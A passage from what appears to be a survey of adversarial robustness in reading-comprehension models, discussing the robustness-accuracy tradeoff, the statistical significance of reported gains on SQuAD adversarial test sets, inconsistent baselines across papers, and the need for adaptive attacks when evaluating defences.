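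*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler case. Suppose a model multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results, and the correct weights are 1 and 0. The ordinary training data contains no information about either weight, so a method that keeps the weights as small as possible sets both to 0.

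If we add one altered example in which both features equal 1 and the correct output is 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The weight that should be 1 is now closer to its correct value, but the weight that should be 0 is further from it. With λ₁ and λ₂ as the average squares of the two features, the average squared error on clean inputs changes from λ₁ to 0.25λ₁ + 0.25λ₂. The error rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁, even though the added example is correct.

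Raghunathan and colleagues' assumptions fit reading comprehension better than those of the stripes example. They require only that an alteration keep the correct answer. They give synonym replacement as an example, and distractors that leave the answer unchanged also qualify. But their proofs concern linear regression, and their experiments use images. Fine-tuning BERT starts from weights already trained on a great deal of text, which may favour quite different solutions from those that a preference for small weights would produce.

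Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation predicts that the loss in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, as it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the reverse on images: adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and hurt it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues saw no loss on MNIST at any size and attribute the difference from Tsipras and colleagues' result to a different starting point for training. Repeating AddSentDiverse training on a quarter, a half and all of SQuAD would show which pattern holds for distractors.

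The evidence on capacity in reading comprehension is also mixed. Clean accuracy fell for the small ELECTRA model and rose for the larger one, as one would expect if limited capacity were the problem, but a possible overlap between training and test data makes that result doubtful. With ESC, clean accuracy rose for BERT-base and fell for BERT-large, though BERT-large may have had less to gain because its clean F1 was already 93.3. Scores on the training questions would also help to test the explanation, because a model that answers them all correctly, with and without distractors, has not run out of capacity.

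If robustness training lowers clean accuracy because there is too little data, unlabelled examples may help solve the problem. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra examples, and a new model trains on these, the original data, and altered versions of both. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of this method removes the loss in clean performance in noise-free linear regression. On CIFAR-10, the method improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack compared with ordinary adversarial training. The closest equivalent in reading comprehension is the set of generated questions from Bartolo's group, which existing models helped to label. Training on these questions raised both RoBERTa's clean score and its robustness, though the size of the clean gain is uncertain.

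The trade-off is still a research problem, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) is a recent attempt to harmonise the two goals within adversarial training.

### Why small embedding changes can raise clean accuracy

Embedding perturbation avoids most causes of lower clean accuracy. It leaves every word in place, so a model can still use word overlap, and the changes are small enough that the answer almost always stays correct.

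The remaining benefit is smoother predictions. In Raghunathan and colleagues' staircase task, the correct function becomes a flat line when the step height is set to zero. The robust solution is then also the simplest, and adversarial training lowers clean error at every sample size because it makes the model less sensitive to noise in the training outputs. The same may be true of a reading-comprehension model whose answer stays the same when its embeddings change by 1%.

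Tsipras and colleagues describe adversarial training as data augmentation that can help when examples are scarce. If so, stronger models should benefit less. On SQuAD 1.1, perturbation reduced clean errors by 13% for BERT-base and 9% for BERT-large, while PQAT reduced them by 9% for RoBERTa-base and 7% for RoBERTa-large. These results fit the prediction, although the two comparisons used different methods. But FreeLB lowered the clean score of a Llama model trained on only 200 SQuAD examples, where augmentation should have helped most.

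Perturbation size also affects clean accuracy. For images, researchers usually choose a size that they want the model to withstand, and Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell as that size grew. In reading comprehension, researchers have tended to choose the size that gives the best score. For standard perturbation of RoBERTa, Yang and colleagues searched values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1 and kept the best. Such a search is unlikely to select a setting that lowers clean accuracy, because a small enough perturbation has almost no effect. The clean gains are real for well-chosen settings, but they do not show that a model could withstand large perturbations without losing clean accuracy.

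### How much could chance explain?

Adv-Q has only 56 questions. BERT's exact matches rose from 32 to 39, or from 57.1% to 69.6%. If the 56 questions are a random sample of all such questions, the 95% margin of error around the original score is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.571\times0.429}{56}}\approx0.13$$

or 13 points either way. The score after retraining just falls inside that range.

A paired test would be more sensitive because both versions of BERT answered the same questions. It would count only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If seven answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.6% of the time. If 12 improved and 5 got worse, also a net gain of seven, that probability would be 14%. Gan and Ng give only the totals, so either split is possible.

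This uncertainty also affects the break-even share. If the true gain on questions like Adv-Q were 2 F1 points instead of 10.67, BERT would break even with 20% of questions altered instead of 5%.

Para-Q has more questions but a much smaller gain, from 848 exact matches to 859 out of 1,062. This gain would be significant at the 5% level in a paired test only if no more than 25 answers had switched between right and wrong. Two training runs of the same model would probably differ on more questions than that. The change in clean F1, −0.12, is just as doubtful, because the margin of error on BERT's clean F1 is about half a point with the roughly 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set.

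AddSent uses 1,000 questions, so a score of 61 has a margin of error of at most 3 points. That is larger than the gains from ESC on BERT-large and from the 2019 perturbation method, though paired tests on individual answers might still find those gains significant. AddSentDiverse's gain of 34.5 points is far too large to be a sampling accident, and its loss of 1.16 points on clean data also exceeds the margin of about 0.7. All these margins are probably somewhat too narrow, because several SQuAD questions come from each paragraph.

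### Training runs and baselines

Margins of error based on the number of questions do not account for randomness in training. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples, produce different models. A significance test on one pair of models can show that one answers better than the other, but not that the training method caused the difference.

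Yang and colleagues ran each RoBERTa experiment four times and reported the spread for some of them. PQAT's scores had a standard deviation between runs of 0.08 points on SQuAD 1.1, 0.21 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.32 on RACE. PQAT beat standard perturbation by 0.23, 0.43 and 0.38 points on these datasets, which is about 2.7, 2.3 and 1.6 times the standard error of each difference. With four runs of each method, the usual significance threshold is about 2.4, so only the advantage on SQuAD 1.1 is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

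Reporting only the best run inflates scores. The best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six about 1.27. If two methods are run the same number of times and their scores vary equally, the bias cancels out when they are compared. Yeh and Chen report the best of "at least three runs", so it may not cancel exactly, though this is unlikely to account for all of QAInfomax's 3.5 points.

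Differences between papers are larger still. With ordinary training, BERT-large scored 61.0 on AddSent in Yang and colleagues' 2019 experiments and 67.8 in Xu and colleagues'. This 6.8-point gap is more than twice the gain from either paper's method. Clean F1 also differed, at 91.4 and 93.3 respectively. The original BERT paper's single model scored 91.1, so Xu and colleagues may have started from a later, stronger release of BERT-large.

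Ranking methods from different papers by final score can give the opposite order to ranking them by gain over their own baselines. Xu and colleagues list ESC's 69.8 on AddSent beside 63.5 for the 2019 perturbation method, which makes ESC look 6.3 points better. But ESC gained 2.0 points over its baseline, while the perturbation method gained 2.5 over its own.

BERT-base's scores vary in the same way. After ordinary training, it scored between 49.9 and 54.0 on AddSent in four papers. With QAInfomax it reached 54.5, only half a point more than BERT-base with ordinary training in the ALUM experiments.

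A common baseline would remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers would start every method from the same pre-trained weights and use the same code, data, computing time and number of tuning attempts. They would also need a separate set of altered questions for choosing settings, to keep the final test unseen. They could then use averages over several seeds and results for individual questions to tell whether a difference of two or three points was real.

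### Attacks aimed at the trained model

A fixed test can overstate robustness because training may remove only the weaknesses that the test covers. According to Tsipras and colleagues, researchers later showed that many early defences for image classifiers were ineffective. A fair test of a model that will face attackers has to include a new search, after training, for inputs that mislead it.

AddSent partly does this by choosing the worst of its distractors for each model, but it cannot write new ones. This selection can also magnify small improvements. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time with each of five distractors, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right 59% of the time. At 92% per distractor, it will get all five right 66% of the time, so a 2-point gain per distractor becomes a 7-point gain in worst-case accuracy. Real errors are not independent, so the effect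 is smaller in practice.

AddOneSent, Para-Q and Adv-Q do not adapt to the model. A new attack on a retrained model would mean writing questions that exploit its remaining weaknesses, or rerunning AddAny's search on it. The same effort should go into attacking the baseline, since more attempts will find more failures in any model.

Training on AdversarialQA doubled RoBERTa's F1 on the hardest fixed test, but people writing new questions still fooled it almost as often as before. The second result is more relevant for a system that people will try to mislead. For a system whose users just word their questions differently, a large fixed set of naturally reworded questions would be a better guide than a new attack, because those users are not looking for its mistakes.
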